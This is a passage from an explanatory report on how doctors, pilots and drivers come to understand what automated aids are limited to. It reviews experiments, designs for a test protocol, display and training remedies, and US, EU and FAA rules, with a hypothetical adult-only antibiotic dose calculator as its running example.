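The intensive care doctors may have done so much better than the radiologists because their task made bad advice easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors had also committed to their own dose before seeing the advice, were under no time pressure, and were explicitly asked whether to stop the system. A child's dose from the antibiotic calculator would look as ordinary as a wrong mammogram category, so the radiologists' results may be a better guide to whether operators would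 catch it.

Newer experiments still vary whether the advice is right. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested whether clinicians' trust matched the quality of the recommendations by having 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, accept or reject advice on 21 written cases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. Its participants did not know whether the system had been validated, so the results cannot show whether a stated limit would have made them more careful.

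Experiments that tell professionals which patients a system is restricted to, then vary whether the patient is one of them, are very hard to find, if any exist. Researchers have therefore largely not measured how often professionals break a restriction they know about. Studies of how doctors respond to bad advice are an imperfect substitute, because a doctor can reject a dangerous dose without knowing the system's scope. Festor and colleagues sensibly recommend teaching clinicians which patients a system is intended for, but their experiment did not test whether knowing this changes what doctors do.

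### Reviewing logs after deployment

Once a hospital is using the calculator, researchers can use its logs to see what staff do with real patients at real speed, without questioning them. Staff may still behave differently if they know that someone reads the logs. Long-term studies of everyday use are rare even for cars. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one on mode awareness, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

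Logs can exaggerate how often operators ignore a restriction, because they include only the occasions when somebody used the system. Suppose the log shows 30 calculations for children in a year, and in 24 of them (80%) the doctor ordered the dose shown. If pharmacy records show that 300 children received the antibiotic, those 24 orders amount to 8% of the children, and doctors may have respected the restriction for most of them by never opening the calculator. To find this out, the hospital has to start from the pharmacy's list of patients. It needs the patient records anyway, because the calculator does not ask for an age.

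A log also cannot show why a doctor ordered a particular dose. She may have looked it up in a children's formulary and found that it happened to match. A reviewer who asks her soon afterwards may learn the reason, but her colleagues will hear about the question.

### Why testers combine measures

A car may have one mode in which the driver must watch the road throughout and another in which the car drives itself under certain conditions. Researchers want to know whether drivers can tell which mode is active, but they have no standard measure. *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining a questionnaire about the driver's knowledge with measures of gaze and of behaviour when the system reaches a limit.

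Plum and Shi explain why behaviour alone is not enough. A driver who understands the mode may still choose to ignore its demands, and one who is confused may do the right thing by chance or because the design steers them towards it. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and bad behaviour is weak evidence of confusion. Each additional measure rules out some of the explanations, as the case of the twelve-year-old shows:

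| Knows that the calculator is for adults only? | Noticed the patient's age? | Relied on the dose? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | She does not know the restriction |
| Yes | No | Yes | She missed the fact that made it apply |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She forgot to apply it, or decided to override it |
| No | Yes | No | She rejected the dose for some other reason |

A test that recorded only the order would not distinguish between the first three doctors, and would pass the fourth, who might rely on the calculator for the next child. The third row still covers two different problems, since the doctor may have forgotten or may have made a decision. Only she can say which, and she may not remember accurately.

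### Comparing with performance without the aid

To tell whether the calculator made care worse, the tester has to know how the doctors would have done without it. Even a complete record of who followed the advice doesn't show that. Suppose that without the calculator the doctors choose an acceptable dose for 60 of 80 adults and 15 of 20 children, and with it for 70 adults and nine children. The total rises from 75 to 79, so the calculator appears to help, but the doctors do much worse with children.

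There are two common ways to get this baseline. In the first, the doctor commits to an answer before she sees the advice, as in the intensive care experiment and in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which used 20 chest X-rays. The tester can then measure the advice's influence by dividing the change in her dose by the change that would have matched the advice exactly. If she first writes 800 milligrams, sees a recommendation of 400 and orders 500, she has moved 300 of the possible 400, an influence of 0.75. This design probably underestimates her reliance on the calculator, because she has to think about the patient before she sees the advice, and at work she may open the calculator first.

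The second way is to have some doctors, or some cases, go without the aid. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a small Japanese trial that did this, with a limit of two minutes per case. Half of the 22 physicians read 16 written cases with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half read them without it. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases. A similar design would suit a scope restriction, with out-of-scope patients replacing the eight cases that had faulty lists.

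### A test protocol

A hospital with 40 doctors who will use the antibiotic calculator could test them as follows.

1. Write down what counts as respecting the restriction. Rejecting the dose, checking it against a children's reference and asking a senior colleague might all be acceptable. Set the highest tolerable failure rate before anyone takes part.
2. Write matched pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age, and run them through the real calculator. Ask specialists who are not taking part to confirm that the cases are believable and that the children's doses do not look absurd.
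3. Tell the doctors that the study is about prescribing with and without the calculator, and that some details will have to wait until the end. Give them the same user guide and training that all staff receive, at least several days beforehand.
4. Have each doctor treat ten patients with the calculator and ten without it, with one child in each set. Half of the doctors should start without the calculator. Place the child at random after the first three patients, and swap the cases between the two sets from one doctor to the next.
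5. Run the test at the speed of a normal shift, with a time limit and a few interruptions. Do not ask about the calculator's scope while the doctors are still prescribing.
6. Record the dose ordered, the time taken, whether the doctor opened the part of the record that shows the age, and any request for help. Count requests for help in the same way for adults and children.
7. After the last patient, and before revealing the purpose, ask whom the calculator is for. Then ask each doctor how old the child was and why she accepted or rejected the dose. Explain the study fully before she leaves, so that nobody goes back to work trusting the calculator for children.
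8. Report the results for adults and children separately, with d′ and the results without the calculator beside them. If everyone or no one follows the advice in one group, d′ becomes infinite, and the usual correction is to add half a case to the number followed and one to the total.
9. Once the calculator is in use, compare its log with the pharmacy's list of children every few months.

If each doctor sees only one child in the calculator set, no doctor can learn from an earlier planted case, but the hospital gets only 40 decisions. If none of the 40 doctors relies on the calculator for the child, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to about 9%. If four do, it runs from about 3% to 24%. The hospital has tested everyone who will use the calculator, but on only one child each and on a day when they knew they were being watched.

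## Which changes to displays, wording and training help?

Better displays, names and training can improve people's understanding of an automated system, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do. Software that withholds advice outside its scope affects behaviour more directly, though it can give users a false idea of what it has checked.

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, argues that no single approach can prevent every surprise, because some operators misunderstand the system while others understand it but lack information about its current state. Training may help a doctor who doesn't know that the antibiotic calculator is for adults only. If she knows this but hasn't noticed that her patient is twelve, showing his age beside the dose would help more.

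Studies of remedies also measure different outcomes. A new screen might reduce a doctor's workload, or a lesson might raise her test score, without changing how she prescribes.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

On a Boeing 777, a pilot may have to check several labels to find out whether the automation is controlling the aircraft's speed. If the autothrottle label reads "SPD", the autothrottle is controlling speed. If the label reads "HOLD" or "THR", the autothrottle is on but is not controlling speed. The autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the pilot then has to read the pitch mode label and check that the autopilot is engaged.

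One simulator experiment kept these labels but added a green border around each reading the automation was controlling, such as speed or altitude. Twelve qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineering professionals monitored five simulated flight situations and called out changes in speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, their eyes rested on each point for less time and they reported a lower workload. Their pupil size, which can indicate mental effort, did not change significantly.

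The experiment did not measure mode errors. Participants only had to notice when a mode label changed, not understand what the new mode meant, and the published results include no error rate even for that task. A shorter look could mean that they understood the display faster or read it less carefully. The lower workload ratings favour the first explanation but do not prove it.

An older NASA study tested understanding directly. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, recruited 27 pilots of the MD-11 airliner, whose mode display used the labels "PITCH" and "IDLE" for more than three different behaviours. Two of these behaviours are easy to confuse:

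- In a *late descent*, the aircraft has flown past the best point to start down. The automation speeds up to get back to the planned path as quickly as possible.
- In a *descent overspeed*, the planned path is too steep. The automation holds its speed and waits for the path to become shallower.

In the study's example, the old display distinguished a late descent from a descent overspeed only by the target speed, 355 knots or 340. The new display showed the words "LATE DESCENT" or "DESCENT OVERSPEED". A pilot who reads "late descent" has a reason to check whether the aircraft can still meet its next altitude restriction.

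One group of pilots flew with the old display and no extra training. A second used a laptop tutor for 90 minutes to two hours the night before, then flew with the old display. The third used the tutor and flew with the new display. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The pilots also assembled the next mode display on a device made of sliding scales.

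| Correct answers | No training | Tutor only | Tutor and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current situation, overall | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Current behaviour of the aircraft | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next situation, overall | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The group with the new display did significantly better than the untrained group on most of these measures. The tutor alone made no significant difference. Feary and colleagues write that the tutor-only group had the higher average on every measure, but the third row is an exception. With only about nine pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from training.

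No pilots used the new display without the tutor, so the study cannot show how much the display would help on its own. The test also favoured the new display because the answer sheet used its phrases. Pilots with the old display had to translate its labels into those phrases, while pilots with the new one could sometimes match the words without understanding them. Greater experience does not explain the better scores with the new display, though, because those pilots averaged 604 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,672 for the untrained group.

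These scores measure whether pilots could describe and predict the automation, not whether they would have avoided a mode error like the one suspected at Strasbourg. The pilots had few chances to make such an error because they were instructed to stay in fully automatic flight for as long as possible.

Dönmez Özkan and colleagues' review of aviation, driving and robotics found that mode displays are often too simple to represent everything the automation can do, but hard to extend without overloading the user. Sound and vibration only partly solve this problem. Cockpit noise can mask sounds, pilots in one study rejected spoken or other audible mode announcements as a main source of information, and vibration can be effective but annoying.

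The reviewers thought it more promising to predict when the user and the automation are likely to conflict, so that the display has to include less explanation. For example, the antibiotic calculator could show a prominent notice only when the patient is a child, instead of a permanent disclaimer that staff learn to ignore. This would require access to the patient's age.

Recent design proposals go further, but they have not yet been shown to reduce errors. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies related to autonomous ships and proposed displays that estimate the operator's mental state and adjust what they explain, and when. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing each piece of data in context, such as a patient's normal heart rate next to an alarm. They revised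 their recommendations after feedback from 21 practitioners, who judged designs rather than working with real patients. Neither proposal guarantees that an explanation will help users catch bad advice, and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not undo the harm from a biased model.

### Names and emphasis

The best evidence on names comes from cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. This evidence applies only indirectly to decision aids, because these systems control the car. But it does show how people interpret a system's name when it conflicts with the limits in the manual.

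Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Interviewers told each driver only the names of two of five systems and asked which behaviours would be safe while using them (AASHTO Journal, *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*). Almost half thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Tesla, which makes Autopilot, called its steering a "hands-on feature" in the manual.

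Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. That is a fair objection to any claim about how owners drive, but the survey is still good evidence of what the name suggests to people who know nothing else about the system, who may include new users and people borrowing the car.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports a road experiment that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Researchers taught 90 drivers to use Cadillac's Super Cruise under one of two false names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience. The others learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included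 all the important safety information.

The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system could respond to hazards such as a construction worker in the road, although the materials stated that it could not. On a motorway drive of about 31 miles, these drivers also spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system disengaged unexpectedly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond.

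The slow responses are the most worrying result. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving under the right conditions, so taking a hand off the wheel was not necessarily a mistake. The study changed the name and the emphasis together, so its results don't show which mattered more. It also had no group that received neutral materials, so it is unclear whether "AutonoDrive" made drivers worse or "DriveAssist" made them better.

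Still, the experiment shows that an accurate statement of a limit can fail when everything around it suggests the opposite. Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive, and some grew, so briefly using the real system did not correct them.

Surveys of owners are harder to interpret. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* compared regular users of three systems. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were the least likely. The IIHS thought design and marketing had probably contributed to the difference. But the systems differed in what they could do, and their owners differed in age or sex, so the systems' names may explain little of the gap.

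A feature's name cannot help drivers who are unsure what equipment their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers decide which assistance features their cars include, and report that many misjudge their vehicle's automation.

A hospital could apply the lesson cheaply by renaming the antibiotic calculator "Adult starting-dose calculator". Doctors could then see two of its restrictions on every screen while using it. They may respond differently from drivers, because their training and colleagues also shape what they expect, so the hospital should repeat the test with the planted child patient after the change.

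### Training that goes beyond a list of limits

*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a web-based program that teaches pilots to read mode displays and choose the right control. In a sample drill, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to climb to 6,000. The pilot has to choose an action, then predict which labels will appear and what the autopilot will try to do. To start the climb, the pilot must both dial in 6,000 and pull the knob. Sarter and Woods had seen pilots miss this kind of second step, entering a target without activating a mode.

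The tutor also labels each control with the effect it would have at that moment. For example, the label on the vertical speed wheel changes when the aircraft begins to level off, because turning the wheel would then cancel the level-off, as happened to the MD-88 captain. As pilots improve, the tutor removes the labels until the pilots are working with an ordinary cockpit display.

Sherry and his co-authors took the tutor's rules from the autopilot's actual software so that the lessons would be accurate even in rare situations. They planned to compare the tutor with ordinary manuals, but their paper contains no results. The laptop tutor in the NASA study had weak results, which is a reason to be cautious about this one. Sherry and his co-authors also note that many airlines avoided such training by posting a notice that restricted a complicated function or by teaching pilots to use only part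 of it.

Recent driver trials separate knowledge from behaviour more clearly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (2025) reports two experiments, each with 60 drivers. In the first, everyone learned what the systems did, how to switch them on and off, and when they were unreliable. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another had extra lessons on issues such as distraction and excessive trust. The second experiment compared videos with training in a real car, and passive demonstrations with active practice.

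All types of training generally made drivers' knowledge more accurate. Feedback produced the greatest gains in the first experiment, and training in a car did better than video in the second. In a simulator, the drivers then met situations that the systems could not handle reliably. The researchers found no evidence that any type of training significantly improved drivers' decisions about switching the systems off.

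Training may still affect behaviour. Every driver received some training before the simulated drive, so the experiments could compare types of training but not training with no training. The groups were also small, with 15 drivers in each group of the second experiment.

Another experiment, described in Devdiscourse's press summary *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency*, gave drivers either minimal instructions, an explanation of how a partial automation system worked, or a lesson about its limits. Those who learned how it worked looked at the car's displays more and took over faster when a sudden braking event required it. The lesson on limits had little measurable effect. Trust rose with experience in all three groups, and drivers whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering.

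This seems to contradict the AutonoDrive experiment, in which drivers who heard more about the system's capabilities did worse. The results may differ because the AutonoDrive materials emphasised convenience when describing capabilities, whereas the later lesson explained how the system worked. Knowing how a system works can help people deduce limits that nobody has listed.

Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what the automation controls in each mode, which data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. Learning which data the automation uses would be especially useful for the antibiotic calculator. A doctor who learns that it uses only a patient's weight and a blood test can work out that it doesn't account for age, allergies or the day of treatment.

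Letting people experience a failure does not seem to have a lasting effect by itself. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied drivers in simulated cars that let them do other things until asked to take over. The drivers' trust dropped immediately after the automation failed, then fully recovered. They monitored the car more during the failure, but not afterwards. A hospital that shows doctors one dangerous recommendation during induction should not expect them to stay alert for months.

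Training helps only if people take it. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, examined how to develop training that drivers would use, but they measured engagement and not whether the training worked. For AI advice, warnings helped in the experiment with invented tissue samples, but participants did not have to recognise which cases fell outside a stated scope.

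### Software that refuses or warns

A system can enforce a restriction at several points. The calculator could require an age before starting, and stop if the patient is under 18. It could also withhold a result if the data fail a check, as ContaCT did by excluding incomplete or poor-quality scans. A learned system could compare each patient with those in its training data and flag any who differ too much.

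Blocking dose advice for children does not rely on the doctor's memory or attention, provided the patient's age is entered correctly. Some clinicians have asked for limits of this kind, though others in the same study wanted to judge for themselves. It is unclear what a doctor would do after being blocked. She might look up a children's dose, or she might enter 18 as the age to get an answer, which would defeat the block and leave a false age in the record.

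A block can also take away useful help. A 17-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms may be more like the adults in the maker's study than like a 12-year-old, but a fixed age limit treats both alike. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the least assertive technology that will do the job and to defer to people. Under that advice, the calculator might block a dose for a 12-year-old but show one for a 17-year-old if the doctor gives a reason. The hospital would then have to check whether doctors gave real reasons or typed anything to get past the screen.

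Automation that rejects a command without giving a reason can be dangerous. Mauro and colleagues asked pilots about an aircraft taking off towards a hill. The pilot had selected a new heading, but the automation kept flying straight ahead because it does not accept turns below a certain height, which most aircraft do not display. Of 178 pilots, 48% gave only acceptable explanations and 32% gave none. The pilots answered on paper, so this does not show how they would have reacted in flight, but it suggests that many would not have known why the aircraft was not turning. A calculator that shows a blank space instead of a child's dose could leave a doctor equally puzzled, and she might simply try again.

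Flags for unfamiliar patients add the problem of false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are out of scope, and the software flags 44 of them along with 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the flags are then false. What the flag achieves depends on how doctors respond:

| How doctors respond | Out-of-scope patients for whom they rely on the advice | In-scope patients who lose the advice |
|---|---|---|
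| They obey every flag | 6 of 50 (12%) | 95 of 950 |
| They override half the flags | 28 of 50 (56%) | About 48 of 950 |

The table assumes that doctors trust every unflagged recommendation and, in the second row, that they are as likely to override a true flag as a false one. In the hypothetical test of the antibiotic calculator, doctors relied on its dose for 60% of the children when it showed no flags. A flag that doctors override half the time would therefore achieve almost nothing.

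A patient can also be outside the software's scope without looking unusual. With only a weight and a blood result, the software may have no reason to flag the twelve-year-old, whose data look like a small adult's. Nor could it detect a doctor using a starting dose on the fourth day of treatment, because her purpose can't be inferred from the numbers she enters.

Enforcing the age limit may make the remaining gaps more dangerous. Once doctors know that the calculator blocks use for children, they may reasonably assume that it would also block use for a patient on the fourth day of treatment. To prevent this, the screen could list what has and has not been checked, for example "Age checked. Allergies and day of treatment not checked." The hospital could test for this effect by giving doctors test cases of fourth-day patients before and after it introduces the age block. If doctors rely on the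 calculator in more of these cases afterwards, the block has misled them about what the calculator checks.

Software can also monitor the user. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week field trial, suggested that people paid less attention to the road with partial automation than when driving manually. The researchers argue for systems that monitor drivers and make sure they pay enough attention. The trial shows why such monitoring might be necessary, but not how well it works. The equivalent for the calculator might be to make doctors open the patient's details before seeing the dose, although they could do so without reading them.

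### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Misreading it addresses | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the readings that automation controls | Missing which readings the automation controls | Experiment with 20 participants: shorter fixations and lower reported workload | Did not measure mode errors |
| Naming the automation's behaviour in plain words | Not knowing what the system is doing or will do next | Feary and colleagues: 80% correct on the current situation, against 65% without the display or training | Everyone with the display also had training, and the test used the display's own phrases |
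| A cautious name and emphasis on limits | Overestimating what the system can do | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020: fewer false beliefs and fewer very slow responses than with the promotional version | Changed name and emphasis together, and concerned cars |
| Training with practice and feedback | Not knowing how the system works or where its limits lie | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025: more accurate knowledge | No type of training clearly improved decisions about when to switch off |
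| Blocking out-of-scope cases | Forgetting a restriction, or missing the fact that makes it apply | Mainly design reasoning: the user cannot follow advice that does not appear | Covers only what the software can check, and may make other uses seem approved |
| Flagging unfamiliar cases | Not noticing that a patient is unlike those in the training data | Mainly design reasoning | False flags encourage overrides, and an out-of-scope patient can look ordinary |

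## Which rules require limits to be stated or tested?

The law sets a minimum for remedies like these. Some rules require a manufacturer only to state a tool's limits, while others also require it to give users the means to understand those limits. Regulators of clinical decision aids usually require no more than this. Aviation regulators also require a manufacturer to show that trained crews can work safely with its equipment.

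### Rules that require a statement

In the United States, a broad duty to disclose the limits of clinical AI ends on 28 December 2026. It applies to electronic health records, the software doctors use to read a patient's history, which often shows them automated advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and nearly all hospitals have it.

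ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) changed what developers had to do to certify the decision aids in their records. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what they had to disclose, including a tool's output, its intended use, its out-of-scope use and a description of its training data. The rule's full phrase was "cautioned out-of-scope use", meaning the tasks, situations and patient groups for which users should not apply the tool. Developers had to write down this scope restriction but could put it behind a link, so a doctor could use a certified tool for years without seeing it.

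ONC removed the requirement in a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, published in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC reasoned that developers had reported little engagement with the information among clinical users. These reports are plausible, since some of the Dutch clinicians described earlier expected nobody to read disclaimers, but the developers benefit from ending the requirement. Low readership could equally justify displaying limits more prominently, and it does not show whether the disclosures helped the hospital staff who choose software.

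The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected because they would have to vet AI tools themselves without standard disclosures. It adds that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6. Until then, hospitals can ask for the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it.

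The European Union is introducing a similar duty in Article 13 of its AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including foreseeable misuse. If the antibiotic calculator were a high-risk AI system and its maker could foresee that doctors would use it for children, the words "adults only" might not be enough, because the maker would have to explain what could go wrong.

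The instructions must be clear and comprehensible to the "deployer", which here would be the hospital, but the hospital's doctors may never read them.

### Rules that require users to be able to understand

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

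Article 14 demands more than written instructions, because a provider could still breach it with a screen that makes the system's limits hard to understand. But it requires only that overseers be *enabled* to understand those limits, as appropriate and proportionate, and it sets no target for how well they must understand them. To show that it complies, a provider might run a study, or might point to its training materials and a well-placed notice.

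These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as the triage of emergency patients. It moved them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. A calculator that only applies a formula written by people would probably not count as AI under the Act.

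US law starts from a different question: whether the software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition, so its makers do not need the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify:

| Criterion | How it might apply to the antibiotic calculator |
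|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test instrument or sensor | Probably met: it uses a weight and a finished laboratory result |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Probably met, for the same reason |
| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Uncertain, because it gives one specific dose |
| 4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Depends on what the maker discloses and how urgent the decision is |

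The stroke software described earlier fails the first criterion because it analyses scans, so it remains a device.

Software that recommends a single dose may not meet the third criterion, which the FDA interprets as covering software that offers options and excluding software that gives a specific treatment output or directive. In January 2026, the FDA added that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

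Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that the FDA did not say such software meets the third criterion, and that the agency's view on enforcement may change. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA also did not explain how it will decide that an option is the only appropriate one. If 750 and 800 milligrams would both be reasonable for a patient, it is unclear whether a calculator that shows only 800 qualifies.

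The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring that doctors understand a tool's limits. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended user and patient population, the required data, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Doctors should be able to learn which groups of patients the developers did not test, and the output should flag missing or unexpected data about the current patient. Because of that last recommendation, a cautious maker might print "Age not checked" beside the calculator's dose.

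Software does not qualify for the exemption just by stating its scope clearly. The FDA describes software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its labelling identifies the intended users and patients, the agency would still treat it as a device, because doctors could not find out exactly which data it used, whether its training cases resembled their own patients, or which factors influenced a recommendation.

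But the exemption depends mainly on what information the developer makes available, and much of that can be in a document that doctors may never open. The FDA says only that developers may need to perform usability testing "in some cases" to check whether doctors understand the information, and it doesn't specify the cases. Exempt software does not go through FDA authorisation, so the developer normally decides whether testing is needed.

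To account for automation bias, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how quickly a doctor has to decide in judging whether she can really review a recommendation. Its main remedy is more information for the doctor about the basis for the advice. That was not enough in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, but their explanations covered individual predictions. A doctor might make better use of a plain list of the kinds of patient on whom the tool has not been tested.

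### Does an urgent decision still rule out the exemption?

Lawyers have interpreted the FDA's new guidance differently. The 2022 version treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, but in January 2026 the FDA removed this from its general discussion of that criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that doctors can now use software in more ways without it qualifying as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, because the agency moved the limitation to the fourth criterion.

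The text supports Covington. The FDA writes that it does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so this software is not. The allowance for single recommendations does not exempt it either, because the software must still meet the other criteria.

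It is less clear whether urgency by itself fails the third criterion. The FDA's three-part summary of that criterion does not mention time, and on 29 January the agency reissued the guidance to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. Yet the guidance still describes several examples, including a sepsis alarm, as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". Most of these products give a specific output and support an urgent decision. The most likely reading is that the specific output fails the third criterion and the urgency fails the fourth. In an example about an insulin calculator for patients, the FDA links urgency only to the fourth criterion, which fits this reading.

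Developers face a more practical problem, which Covington also raises: the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Its paired examples give some idea of where the line falls:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA would regulate the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
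| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

Other cases are less obvious. The FDA counts software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead the prediction is made. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests intravenous fluids is among the exempt examples, although some of those patients may need fluids quickly. The antibiotic calculator could be classed either way, because the same screen might give doses for a patient with sepsis, who needs the first dose urgently, and for a patient with a mild infection, who can wait while the doctor reads how the formula works.

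### Rules that require evidence

Rule 25.1302, set out in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. An airliner manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crew members can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment's intended functions, both for each system individually and in combination with the others.

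The rule then sets requirements for the design:

- Controls and information must be clear, unambiguous and accessible, with a precision that suits the task.
- Where safe operation requires it, pilots must be able to tell what effect their actions have had.
- Behaviour of the equipment that matters in operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and pilots must be able to intervene.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service.

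The last requirement excludes errors of manual flying skill, recklessness and malice. The others correspond closely to the problems in earlier cockpits. The MD-88 autopilot, for example, was hardly predictable, because turning a wheel could cancel both the level-off and the only remaining limit on the climb.

The FAA adopted the rule in 2013. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) explains that the agency wanted to reduce errors caused by design and help crews detect and manage the rest. FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), an advisory circular written to match the European guidance, includes a chapter on how a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance. The evidence can include a comparison with a design already in service, an engineering analysis, pilot evaluations in a mock-up or simulator, and flight tests. More novel or complex equipment calls for stronger evidence,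 so a familiar radio panel might need only a comparison, whereas a new autopilot mode would probably need pilot evaluations in a simulator.

Unlike the naloxone comprehension test, the rule does not specify how many people must take part or what share must interpret a display correctly. Its value also depends on which situations the manufacturer tests. Sarter and Woods's pilots handled routine tasks well but failed on unusual ones, so the 737-300's automation could have passed an evaluation made up of routine flights. The rule also relies on users being trained, and a hospital cannot assume that a temporary doctor opening a calculator for the first time has been.

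Some medical rules require evidence from users, including the FDA's special controls for heart-rhythm software. The rules for stroke software do not, although a missed stroke can be at least as harmful as a missed arrhythmia. Both products are regulated devices, so classing a tool as a device does not guarantee that anyone tests whether its users understand it.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI-enabled devices more generally. It recommends that manufacturers explain a model's limitations to users and evaluate whether users can find and interpret the information they need. Even if finalized, the guidance would not bind manufacturers the way the requirement for heart-rhythm software does.

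ONC used to require developers of health record software to run summative tests, which try out a finished design with users, and report the results. Under HTI-5, developers attest to their design process instead. The tests checked whether people could use the software safely, not specifically whether they understood its scope, but hospitals could at least see that it had been tested with users.

### Should exempt tools reach doctors without a test?

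The first argument for lighter rules is that delaying a useful tool also harms patients. If a tool helps doctors choose better treatments, patients miss out each month it waits for authorisation, and incident reports don't record that harm. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January guidance as part of an effort to bring digital health products, especially those with AI, to market faster and encourage their use. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

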